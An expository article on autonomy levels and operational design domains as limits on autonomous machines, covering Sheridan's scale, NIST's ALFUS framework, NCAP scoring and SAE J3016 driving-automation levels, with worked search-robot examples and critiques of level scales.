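# Autonomy Levels and Operational Design Domains as Limits on the Behaviour of Autonomous Systems

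## What autonomy levels and operating domains limit

Autonomy levels and operational design domains specify in advance what a machine may do when nobody directs each of its actions. An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much of a task the machine performs instead of a person. An operational design domain (ODD, or "domain" for short) lists the operating conditions that engineers designed a system for, such as dry roads in one city by daylight for a self-driving car. Level scales developed in research on remote control and then in military robotics, and domains come from the car industry.

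A person steering a machine by hand can judge each movement as it happens. When the machine chooses its own movements, whether for a minute or a day, someone has to judge beforehand what it should do in situations they can only partly foresee. Those judgments have to be definite enough for an engineer to build to and an authority to check.

### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from a working group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up with engineers from government agencies and their contractors. The group's glossary, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), defines an *unmanned system* as a powered physical system that carries out assigned tasks in the physical world with no human operator aboard its principal components. The definition includes drones, ground robots, underwater vehicles and stationary sensors, but excludes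 missiles and artillery. The operator's control unit can count as part of the system.

A *task* is a named activity done to reach or maintain a goal, and a *mission* is the highest-level task assigned to the system. For a robot searching a collapsed building, the mission might be to find survivors on the ground floor, and one task might be to cross a particular corridor. The *operator* is the person who drives the robot remotely or steps in at expected points. In the glossary, this role is separate from that of a supervisor, who watches one or more robots and gives directions only at the mission level.

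A *decision policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation. Engineers can write the rule by hand, for example "turn back where the floor slopes more than 20 degrees". They can also train a program from examples, for instance to turn camera images into steering commands, but then there is no written rule to read.

*Adaptation* is a change during a mission in the system's mode, plan, decision policy, memory or tools. NIST defines a narrower term, "adapt to conditions", for a system that can no longer continue its original mission because its surroundings or operation have changed. Such a system may plan again on board, hover or stop until the operator gives further instructions, or carry on in a degraded condition. None of these responses changes the decision policy. If the search robot finds the corridor blocked and takes another, it has changed its plan but still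 chooses corridors by the same rule. If the robot learns from each slip on the rubble and starts to steer differently, its decision policy has changed, so any earlier tests were run on a different policy.

The glossary also names four modes of operation: remote control, teleoperation (in which the operator works from the robot's sensor feedback), semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. In the fully autonomous mode, the system accomplishes its mission without human intervention, adapting to conditions "within a defined scope". NIST thus assumes that someone has set limits even for a fully autonomous system, and that the system will change within them.

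### Who decides, and under what conditions

An autonomy level specifies whether the person or the machine makes decisions, while an operating domain covers the conditions in which the system should operate.

A system's autonomy level does not determine its operating domain, nor does the domain determine the level. A shuttle that runs without a driver, but only along one fenced mile of road, at walking pace and in dry conditions, has a high level and a very small domain. A lane-keeping system has a low level if a driver must watch the road throughout, even if its domain is wide enough to include almost any motorway, by day or night. The shuttle is "more autonomous", but a buyer who knew only that would not know where it could operate.

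In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers of automated road vehicles, Hawkins traces the limits of an operating domain to shortfalls in what the vehicle can perceive and how reliably it can act. For example, cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight from an oblique angle, and water or ice on the road lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance. Changing how much of the driving a person does may be a sensible response to low sun, but a scale of autonomy levels cannot record the sunlight itself.

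In practice, a rule usually needs both an autonomy level and an operating domain. For example, "The car may drive itself on this motorway in dry weather, and the driver must take over in rain" sets a level for each of two conditions. Without the conditions, the level would apply everywhere, and readers need the level to know whether anyone should be in the driving seat.

### Describing, permitting and enforcing

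People use autonomy levels and operating domains in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the terms are the same in each. A manufacturer uses them to *describe* what a system can do alone and in what conditions. An authority, employer or commander uses them to *permit* operation at a certain level in certain conditions. A mechanism *enforces* these limits by preventing the system from exceeding them or stopping it if it does.

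NIST's levels of autonomy are descriptive. Its glossary defines a level as an index of a system's capability to perform its missions independently of human interaction. A robot may be able to cross a building alone while the fire service that owns it requires an operator to approve every doorway. That requirement does not change the robot's level on NIST's scale. Because the robot can do more than it is permitted to do, someone still has to make sure it waits at the doors.

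A description does not help with that last step. Suppose the data sheet for the search robot gives a working range of 100 metres from the operator, and the fire service orders its crews never to send the robot further. The robot's radio link reaches 300 metres and its software contains no range check, so the robot keeps going past 100 metres. The data sheet still accurately describes what the maker designed for, and the order is still in force.

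Suppose the same robot is on a 100-metre tether, a cable that joins it to the operator's control unit. NIST includes the tether among its terms and notes that it restricts the robot's range to the length of the cable. This limit holds even if the crew has never seen the order and the navigation software has a fault. The drawback is that it holds regardless of circumstances, so the robot can't reach a survivor lying at 110 metres.

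An emergency stop enforces a limit differently, because a person has to trigger it. In NIST's definition, the operator's command removes power from all moving functions and from any other function that could cause a safety hazard. The command takes effect at once, overrides every other control, and stays in effect until the operator resets the system. This is among the strongest forms of enforcement, but it does not suit every machine at every moment. NIST notes that a drone might use the function only on the ground, since an emergency in flight calls for procedures designed for it. Someone therefore also has to work out in advance when an emergency stop can be used.

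Defining an operating domain also doesn't keep a vehicle inside it. Hawkins wants developers to define the limits explicitly and demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when the defined conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A car whose domain excludes low sun will still drive into low sun unless the car or a person monitors the light.

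A description of the operating domain does not prevent unsafe behaviour by itself, but a bad one can do harm. Hawkins points out that developers can use the domain to define their test environments and simulations and to assess how well their data cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. If they leave out an important condition, the whole safety process may miss it, and the vehicle may then encounter a hazard on the road that nobody prepared it for.

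### The first scale of levels

Level scales are older than any of these standards, and they began as a response to the cruder view that a function is performed either by a machine or by a person. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Applied function by function, this definition encourages that view.

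In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published an early guide to dividing labour between people and machines, a list of what each does better. He listed people as better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, and machines as better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. A designer could use the list to assign each function to whichever was better at it. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a much later book by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls the list obviously out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people in several of the categories.

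The best-known alternative to all-or-nothing automation is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The report reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, with most attention to the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard to work an arm by hand from the surface, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs underwater on its own. The practical options lay between full manual control and full autonomy, and the scale puts them in order.

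One decision in such a job is whether to grip a particular nut on the seabed and unscrew it. The levels, paraphrased, apply to that decision as follows.

- **Level 1:** the person does the whole job of deciding, and the computer at most carries out the result.
- **Levels 2 to 4:** the computer works out options or proposes one of them, and the person remains free to ignore it.
- **Level 5:** the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
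- **Level 6:** the computer selects an action and will carry it out unless the person stops it in time.
- **Level 7:** the computer does the whole job and must then tell the person what it did.
- **Levels 8 and 9:** the computer does the whole job and reports only on request (8), or only if its own program determines that the person should know (9).
- **Level 10:** the computer also determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

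The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale for anyone who wants to set a limit. If the link to the surface fails, a level 5 system leaves the nut on because no approval arrives, while a level 6 system removes it because no veto arrives. Above level 6 the person can no longer prevent the action, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. Someone who assumes that each step gives up an equal share of control will misjudge both the step to level 6 and the steps above it.

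*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were meant to counter the then popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels came with no guidance for designers on how to use them, and the book answers that the original report was never meant to provide any. That seems a fair defence of the report. It also means that a level's number alone doesn't justify choosing it, so a designer can't use the scale to show that the nut calls for level 5 rather than level 7.

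### Four functions, four levels

The scale is also limited because it treats the job as one decision. Most jobs contain several kinds of work, and a machine may do a lot of one kind and little of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

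The search robot can have several levels at once, so a single number for it would average levels that have little to do with each other. Suppose it sweeps its cameras and microphones around each room without help, which is a high level of information acquisition. It marks shapes that might be people and leaves the operator to confirm them, which is a medium level of analysis. The operator alone chooses the next room, so the level for deciding is low. The robot then drives there by itself, so the level for carrying out the action is high.

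A rule that "a person must make the decision" constrains only one of the four functions. If the robot's analysis fails to mark a survivor under a blanket, the operator chooses the next room using a screen that does not show that survivor. This complies with the rule because the operator has full authority over the decision, but the robot has still determined much of the outcome.

Parasuraman and colleagues also intended their model for a more practical purpose than the 1978 scale, as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They took this choice seriously because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. An operator who used to watch every camera image and now confirms marked shapes has a different job and can make different mistakes. In their model, a designer first considers such effects on human performance, then the automation's reliability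 and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

A system's autonomy level can change over time as well as differ between functions. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), the companion volume to the glossary, allows a system to have a nominal level while its level at any moment changes with the environment or the operation during a mission, within the limits of its design. The level on a robot's data sheet may therefore differ from the level at which it is operating when something goes wrong.

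### When the two tools appeared

By the early 2000s several American agencies, including the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Science Board and NIST, had begun to describe levels of autonomy for their own programmes. The working group behind the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS) formed to bring these efforts together. At its first meeting, held at NIST on 18 July 2003, people from more than 20 military and civilian government organisations presented their needs for air, ground, surface-water and underwater vehicles. The group chose the US Army's Future Combat Systems as its first partner programme because that programme had the largest collection of military robots that planners expected to become more autonomous.

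By December 2007 the group had held 17 workshops and changed its central idea. According to NIST, that idea was at first "levels of autonomy". The group later renamed it *contextual autonomous capability*, which describes a system by the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. A framework intended to measure who decides now included the environment, but as a measure of difficulty rather than a list of conditions in which a system should or should not run.

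The operational design domain provides such a list. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the term in J3016, the standard that also sets out its levels of driving automation. Hawkins credits the definition to the standard's 2014 edition. SAE has revised the text since then, and the wording he gives may come from a later edition, so the 2014 date is more reliable for the standard than for the term.

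## How ALFUS scores the autonomy of an unmanned system

By 2007 the ALFUS working group had concluded that a level of autonomy means little unless the reader also knows what the machine is doing and where. NIST gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash cycle. A scale that counted only human involvement would rank it alongside the most advanced robots, even though washing clothes is a simple job and little happens inside a closed drum that the designers did not expect.

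ALFUS scores a system's contextual autonomous capability on three axes: *mission complexity*, *environmental complexity* and *human independence*. The term "autonomy level" now refers only to human independence, and the other two scores give its context. On scales from 0 to 10, a washing machine might score 10 for human independence and close to 0 for both mission and environmental complexity.

The least capable systems perform simple tasks by remote control in a simple environment. A system in the middle of the range plans and carries out the tasks of a mission that an operator has specified, and relies on the operator for about half of the input. The most capable systems complete the most complex missions, adapt to the widest range of changes and need no operator.

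### What the three axes measure

Each axis has its own metrics, which are separate measurements that evaluators later combine into a score for the axis.

The metrics for human independence come closest to a traditional scale of levels. Evaluators measure the share of mission time that an operator spends interacting with the system and the share of the mission plan that people prepared beforehand. They also record how detailed the operator's commands are, from assigning only the mission, through setting goals, tasks or a route, to controlling individual motors. Other metrics cover the operator's workload and the system's ability to communicate with the right people without prompting. Members of the group also proposed Sheridan's levels as a metric but left that for further study.

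A robot can do much better on one of these metrics than on another. Suppose the search robot needs its operator for only 10 minutes of a 100-minute search, but the operator uses those minutes to choose every room to search. The robot does well on interaction time, which is only 10% of the search, but much worse on how detailed its commands must be.

Mission complexity has four groups of metrics: tasks and tactics, collaboration, planning, and situational awareness. Evaluators count how many subtasks a mission contains, how many kinds of knowledge it requires and how many decisions depend on one another. They also assess how much of the mission the system can perform without a plan made in advance. NIST notes that a mission for a large group of robot teams tends to be complex, but a single vehicle's task may also be complex if it has to identify one person in a large city.

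The group tried two approaches to environmental complexity, starting with a catalogue of conditions such as soil, slope, weather, obstacles, traffic and radio interference. The difficulty of each condition depended heavily on the machine and on the other conditions. Clay, for example, may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light vehicle.

The group also proposed a more general measure, the *solution ratio*, which compares the choices open to a robot with the choices that would serve its task:

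environmental complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of correct choices

If the search robot is in rubble and could try eight headings, but only two are passable, the ratio is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. In the middle of a flat, empty field, all eight headings would be passable, so the ratio would be 1. If no heading is passable, the environment is infinitely complex by this measure. If the robot has broken down and has no choices, the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

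Counting choices does not measure how hard each one is to carry out. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, though the tunnel is far harder to navigate. NIST therefore also grades difficulty, and rates a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle as "highly restrictive".

The ratio also depends on how finely an engineer divides the choices. If the robot has 16 headings instead of 8, and each of the two gaps in the rubble still takes up one heading, the ratio rises from 4 to 8 although the rubble has not changed. The group had not yet defined how to convert the ratio into a score out of 10, so a ratio of 4 does not mean a score of 4.

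### From individual tasks to a mission score

To score a mission, evaluators choose the relevant metrics and give each a weight. They break the mission into tasks and subtasks, apply the metrics to the lowest-level tasks, and average the results level by level to get a score for the whole mission.

Evaluators who break a mission down differently may reach different scores. NIST asks for tasks with clear starting, intermediate and final states, and for subtasks that together complete the task above them. In driving, "stay in lane" and "turn right" are mid-level tasks, while steering angles and throttle positions are at a lower level. If a system is still a concept and evaluators cannot break its mission down fully, they can apply the metrics to the first level of tasks instead.

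NIST illustrates the arithmetic with a military mission to scout a route, called Conduct_Route_Reconn. One of its tasks is Tactically_Follow, which includes the subtask Move_to_Standoff_Position. On two metrics of mission complexity this subtask scores 6 and 8, with weights of 1 and 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 15.6 ÷ 2 = 7.8

The document divides by the number of metrics, but a weighted average would normally divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which would give about 7.1. With the document's method, two perfect scores of 10 would average (10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The weight of 1.2 also conflicts with another passage, which allows only a weight of one, or zero for irrelevant metrics, until the group has agreed on guidelines. With two weights of one, the subtask scores 7.

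The example only illustrates a planned software tool, so it isn't a fair basis for judging the whole framework. But if a commander barred a vehicle from any task scoring above 7.5, this subtask would be allowed under two of the calculations and forbidden under the third, even though all three use the same two measurements.

An average can also hide a weakness. Suppose a robot scores 8 for tactical behaviour and 2 for perception. The average is 5, but the robot cannot manoeuvre around things it fails to see. NIST recommends using the lower score in such cases. The lower score seems the better default for setting a limit, since a single missing capability may cause an accident.

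To give the scores a shared meaning, the group wrote reference descriptions for each part of the scale. This is an abridged version:

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Human interaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Missions for teams of teams; all planning in real time | Smallest share of correct choices; greatest change and uncertainty | System works on its own | Approaching zero |
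| 7–9 | Team missions; much real-time planning | Small share of correct choices; highly dynamic, adversarial | People set strategic goals; system informs them | 6–35% |
| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle; limited real-time planning | Moderate share of correct choices; dynamic but simple | People set tactical goals and approve decisions | 36–65% |
| 1–3 | Skills of a subsystem | Large share of correct choices; static and simple | People decide and set waypoints | 66–95% |
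| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control | No figure |

Users decide which level applies within a band. One evaluator could therefore give a robot with an interaction time of 20% a 7, and another could give the same robot a 9, without either making a mistake.

### Why the group distrusted a single number

Evaluators could average the three axis scores into one index, but the group's consensus was that such an index is too simple to convey much about autonomy. NIST illustrates the problem with the profiles (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6), which give the scores for mission, environment and human independence in that order. Each adds up to 15, so all three would have the same average despite their differences.

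According to the reference table, the (5, 5, 5) system handles tasks for one vehicle in moderately difficult surroundings, with a person involved about half the time. The (2, 5, 8) system can do only simple tasks in those surroundings, but needs much less help. The (7, 2, 6) system takes part in complex team missions, but only in static, simple surroundings. A rescue commander working in shifting rubble should reject the (7, 2, 6) system immediately, but could not tell this from the total score, which is 15 for all three systems.

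An appendix tests an even coarser index. It replaces each score with a number from 0 to 3 for its band and adds the three numbers, on the hypothesis that every step carries equal weight. All three profiles then come out at level 6. So does the combination 3 + 3 + 0, which could describe a machine that performs complex missions in hostile surroundings while a person drives it by remote control throughout. The (2, 5, 8) system needs a person for at most 35% of the mission, so level 6 does not indicate whether an operator must be present.

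### How a score could become a limit

The three scores are more useful for setting limits when an authority compares them with what a mission requires. NIST postulates that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between the required capability and the system's actual capability on any of the three axes. If the system meets or exceeds every requirement, users can expect a lower risk, though some risk may remain.

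Suppose a search requires 4 for mission complexity, 7 for environmental complexity and 5 for human independence, because the radio link may fail inside the building. The available robot scores 7, 4 and 6 on the same axes. Its total of 17 exceeds the mission's 16, but the robot falls three points short on environmental complexity. Its spare capability for complex missions does not help it cross the rubble, so an authority that applied the postulate axis by axis would keep it out of the building.

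NIST describes several uses for ALFUS scores. A buyer could specify minimum scores in a contract. Rescue services could rate disaster sites by environmental complexity and certify robots for particular ratings. An organisation could keep a database of missions and their scores, then look up which robot matches a new situation.

In each case, ALFUS would work as an admission test before the mission starts. How well the test works depends on the postulate, for which the document presents no experiment. The document also does not estimate how much more risk a three-point gap adds than a one-point gap, or specify a gap at which a mission should not go ahead.

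The test also sets only a minimum level of independence. Under the postulate, a robot with more independence than a mission requires is no riskier than one with just enough. The test therefore cannot enforce an upper limit on a capable robot's independence, such as the fire service's rule that an operator must approve every doorway.

### What enforcement would need

A mechanism that enforced an ALFUS limit would have to measure the scores, but many of the scales it needed did not exist. For operator workload, the ALFUS group had only the labels low, medium and high. Its members considered measuring the number of screens an operator handles, the number of mouse clicks a task takes, or the time the operator can safely look away, but did not choose among them.

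The mission and environment axes also overlap. A wall in the search robot's path is part of the environment, but getting around it is part of the mission, so evaluators could count the same difficulty twice. The group considered merging the axes but kept them separate. It could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person helps. One side argued that people and machines break a task down differently, and the other that the mission's requirements stay the same whoever performs it.

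Even a well-defined environmental score might not apply to every machine. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, but the small one can cross a bridge that is too narrow for the large one. A rescue service therefore could not post "environment level 6" at the entrance to a building and expect it to mean the same for every robot.

Another problem is that the percentage of a mission during which a person had to intervene is known for certain only when the mission is over. Ten minutes into a search, an operator who has intervened for two minutes cannot tell whether the final figure will be 20% or 70%. The robotics wiki page *Autonomy levels* therefore contrasts later predictive measures with retrospective assessments of how autonomously a system performed. NIST had not settled how evaluators should define scores that change during a mission.

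The level on a data sheet is not a reliable substitute either. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) points out that designers can specify a level during development, but operators and observers have no way to measure it in the field. Behaviour that emerges during operation may be more or less autonomous than the designers stated, and neither is desirable. An inspector who suspected that a robot was exceeding its permitted level would struggle to prove it.

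NIST discusses protective mechanisms in a passage on possible future work, using an eight-layer safety model borrowed from factories. The layers range from inherently safe equipment through alarms and automatic shutdown to the evacuation of the surrounding community, and each acts when the ones below it fail. These layers could stop a machine or protect people from it, but the ALFUS group only sketched how ALFUS might describe them and did not connect them to the scores.

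### Scoring a machine without its mission

The Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) was meant to avoid some of these problems by leaving out the mission and the environment. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) proposed it for unmanned ground vehicles. Evaluators test the vehicle's components separately and use the results to predict how autonomously it could operate. This gives them a score before the vehicle goes anywhere, without having to break down every possible mission.

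Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) scored seven small drones on Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*. NCAP divides a drone's operation into four layers: perception, modelling, planning and execution. A drone that only collects sensor data is at level 0. At level 1 it builds a model from the data, for example by detecting an object in a camera image. At level 2 it can also plan a path, and at level 3 it can carry out the plan without human help. Three of the drones reached level 3, one was at level 1 and three were at level 0.

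The measure adds a second score for the components' performance. Hertel and colleagues used ten features, including flight time, range, weight and camera resolution, and tried five ways of combining them. One drone came first every time. With all features weighted equally, however, the level 1 drone came second by one method and last by three others, so its rank depended largely on the choice of formula.

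NCAP originally added the component score to the autonomy level. Hertel and colleagues objected that the level sorts drones into classes while the component score measures a quantity, so their sum has no clear meaning. In their data, one of their methods gives a level 0 drone a component score of 3.81 and the level 1 drone a score of 2.29. Adding level and score would give totals of 3.81 and 3.29, so the drone with no autonomy would appear more autonomous. They preferred to plot the level and the component score as separate coordinates, much as the ALFUS group had preferred to keep its three axes separate.

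NCAP solves the problem of timing but leaves out the context that the washing machine example showed was necessary. A level 3 drone can avoid obstacles, but a fire crew cannot tell from its level whether it can avoid them in smoke. *Autonomy levels* also explains that a machine that fails its mission completely without human help has the same NCAP level as one that succeeds.

A later measure, Mission Performance Potential, takes the mission into account again by predicting the best performance a system could achieve on a particular mission at a particular autonomy level. Its designers assumed that raising the autonomy level can worsen performance on some tasks. If they were right, an authority cannot assume that a system performs best at its highest autonomy level.

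### The case for abandoning levels

The most direct attack on level scales came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. In the Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force that had reviewed many of the department's studies on levels of autonomy recommended abandoning the levels. The Board wanted the armed forces to use autonomy more and believed that the debate over levels was wasting time and money.

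Its main objection was that levels draw designers' attention to the computer and away from how well the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. In practice, it performs many functions at once, and a person may control some while the computer handles others.

The Defense Science Board particularly criticised programmes that used levels as development roadmaps, with each higher level as the next milestone. In its view, engineers who followed these roadmaps built brittle systems that needed extra staff when conditions changed. It blamed popular versions of Sheridan's levels for many of these roadmaps, and noted that the original levels were only a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given time.

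These objections apply to ALFUS only in part. The group scored each task separately, so one system could have different levels for different tasks, and the group allowed for levels to change during a mission. However, averaging the task scores loses that detail. The human independence axis also counts any time spent with an operator as a lack of autonomy, so a robot that spends half its time working well with an operator scores lower on this axis than one that works alone and does the job badly.

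The Board's evidence for brittleness is harder to assess. The Board drew on the studies it had reviewed and on its observations of military programmes. But it also reported that the armed forces had rushed unmanned systems into war zones without enough training, support or time to work out how to use them. These problems could explain some of the extra staff, so it is difficult to tell how much the levels contributed.

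The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine each system from three points of view instead of using levels. The *cognitive echelon* view covers who uses the autonomy, from the operator of a single vehicle to a team leader and a mission commander. The *mission timeline* view covers how the division of work between people and computers changes from preparation to completion. In the *trade space* view, designers consider what they give up for each improvement. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected situations may perform poorly in unexpected ones, and showing people more of the battlefield may overload them with data and slow their decisions.

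A designer using these views might let the search robot steer itself, have the operator choose rooms, and leave the decision to end the search with the commander, rather than ask which level to build. During preparation, the team would specify what the robot may do if it loses contact. The Board mentions setting "permissible delegation of authority and bounds on actions" as part of planning before a mission. Such bounds are closer to a usable limit than an average score of 5, although the framework has no mechanism to hold the robot to them.

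The Defense Science Board returned to the subject four years later in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), with more emphasis on what happens after deployment. The study called for systems that let operators or other machines readily determine whether the system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and take action if it is not. Such a check would address the timing problem that makes ALFUS scores hard to enforce.

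### Why researchers still use levels

Many researchers continued to find levels useful. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) proposes six, even though it describes autonomy as a continuous scale, an observation the Board had used to argue against levels. The practical argument for keeping them is that people who design, use and test spacecraft need a working description of autonomy and a way to tell one another which capability they are discussing.

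That is a reasonable answer to the objection that autonomy has no natural steps. Temperature has none either, and people still find it useful to set a thermostat in whole degrees. But it doesn't answer the objection about design, because engineers can agree on what level 4 means and still neglect the operator when they build a level 4 system.

Autonomy levels may be easier to justify as permissions than as design goals. An authority can require a person to approve each action without believing that approval marks a natural stage of machine intelligence. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, uses a scale from A0 to A5 as permissions. It would cap robots that physically assist people at A2, with live supervision, and offers no route to approval for A5, the level of open autonomy. If a robot stopped meeting the conditions of its permission, the permission would be suspended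 and the robot's level would automatically drop by one. Unlike an ALFUS score, the level would determine what a robot may do.

### ALFUS in 2025 and 2026

ALFUS is still in use, mainly as a vocabulary and a simple scale of human involvement. SAE International turned the group's terms into a recommended practice, *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2013), and reaffirmed it in 2019. On 17 June 2025, SAE gave the current edition the status "stabilized", which means that the document remains available but SAE no longer reviews it on a regular schedule.

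Researchers also still cite the framework, in papers such as *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), the latter about software. But a citation is weak evidence of use, and recent published examples of the full three-axis scoring are hard to find.

*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFUS to describe how much of the accelerators' operation runs without people at Fermilab, a particle accelerator laboratory in Illinois. The paper attributes five levels to ALFUS, from 0 for constant human involvement to 4 for minimal involvement. Most of the laboratory's automation is at level 1 or below. An operator who sets a magnet's current by hand is working at level 0, and a script that tunes equipment to specified target values is at level 1. Level 2 includes scans of the particle beam that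 improve their own settings as they run, but most of these are still in development under expert supervision.

This version of ALFUS keeps the score for human independence but drops those for mission and environment, so it has returned to the kind of scale that the washing machine example was meant to discredit. That may be a sensible simplification for one laboratory whose staff already know the machines and what they do, but the surroundings still matter. Miceli and colleagues report that the automatic controllers work quickly and reliably as long as conditions stay within a range that experts have defined. When conditions drift outside that range, as they often do, an expert has to come to the control room, take new measurements and update the settings. The level shows how much the controllers depend on people, but staff also need a description of the range to know when to call the expert.

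## How an operational design domain is specified

Like Fermilab's operators, engineers who build automated vehicles need descriptions of how much the system does without people and in what range of conditions. Standards bodies have published documents for both. J3016 defines the levels, and its current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, helped write this edition and publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, but no new edition has appeared yet.

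The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, used "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain", so the definition that Hawkins dates to 2014 must come from a later edition. SAE dropped the older term because it was imprecise and left out many of the relevant conditions.

### The driving task and its fallback

SAE's levels divide up the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, signals and the horn. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task, so a taxi company does not raise its vehicles' level by letting software choose their trips.

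*Fallback* is what the person or the system does when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its domain. A person may take over. Otherwise the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may have one without the other. For example, a system that drives well in a traffic jam may be unable to reach the hard shoulder after one of its radars fails.

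The six levels follow from who performs each part:

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
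| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the driver must watch the road at all times, even if the car steers and brakes by itself. At level 3 the person in the driver's seat can stop watching but must respond when the system signals for help, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At level 4 the person can sleep, because the system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition on its own. A system that can do this only where the road has a free shoulder is still at level 3, because it sometimes depends on the person.

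An autonomy level applies to a feature rather than a car. The same car may have a level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature for parking. The car's level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

Manufacturers assign these levels themselves, and SAE acknowledges that no set of tests could conclusively verify them. A level describes how the manufacturer intends the person and the system to share the driving. A level 3 feature therefore remains at level 3 even if the person falls asleep and nobody is ready to take over. A level 4 prototype remains at level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

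SAE also insists that the level numbers are names and do not rank the systems. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people still use them as a ranking. The paper also cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no level 3 car was on sale in Europe. The levels may not be to blame, since marketing and product names also affect what buyers believe, but the survey is a reason not to rely on a level number to tell the public what a car can do.

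### Why a level needs a domain

SAE defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Each feature has only one domain, which can contain any number of conditions.

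Airport shuttles, like the fenced shuttle described earlier, have operated at level 4 for decades, but SAE notes that a level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task. Two vehicles at the same level can also differ in an important way. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) points out that one level 4 vehicle might be able to drive at night and another might not.

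SAE requires an accurate description of any feature from level 1 to level 4 to include both its level and its operational design domain, and calls the combination a *usage specification*. An example is "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres". A passenger who knows only that a feature is level 4 knows that nobody needs to take over, but not whether the vehicle will run in the rain.

How strictly the domain limits a feature's use also depends on the feature's level. The driver decides when it is appropriate to switch on a level 1 or 2 feature, and so can use a motorway feature on a country lane unless the manufacturer has added a safeguard. SAE expects level 3 and 4 systems to switch on only within their domains and to detect when they are about to leave them.

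A narrow domain does not prove that a vehicle is incapable of more. SAE notes that manufacturers may also set limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue. For example, a taxi service may stop at the city boundary because it found too few customers beyond it.

### What "unlimited" means at level 5

Levels 4 and 5 divide the work between person and system in the same way and differ only in their domain. Without that distinction, a vehicle that could drive itself only around one car park would share the highest level with one that could drive itself anywhere.

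SAE sets the limits of level 5's "unlimited" domain by comparison with human drivers. A level 5 system must handle all road conditions in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage in an ordinary car. It may pull over and wait during a flood or a white-out snowstorm. It also remains at level 5 if the manufacturer restricts it to one country for legal or commercial reasons. Kim and colleagues note that even experts can therefore disagree about the boundary between levels 4 and 5.

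A system designed for level 5 does not automatically drop to level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle, because the level expresses the manufacturer's design intention. Evidence about how the system performs can therefore hardly settle a debate over its level. Level 5 is the least useful of the six levels for limiting a vehicle's behaviour, since it comes with no list of conditions to check.

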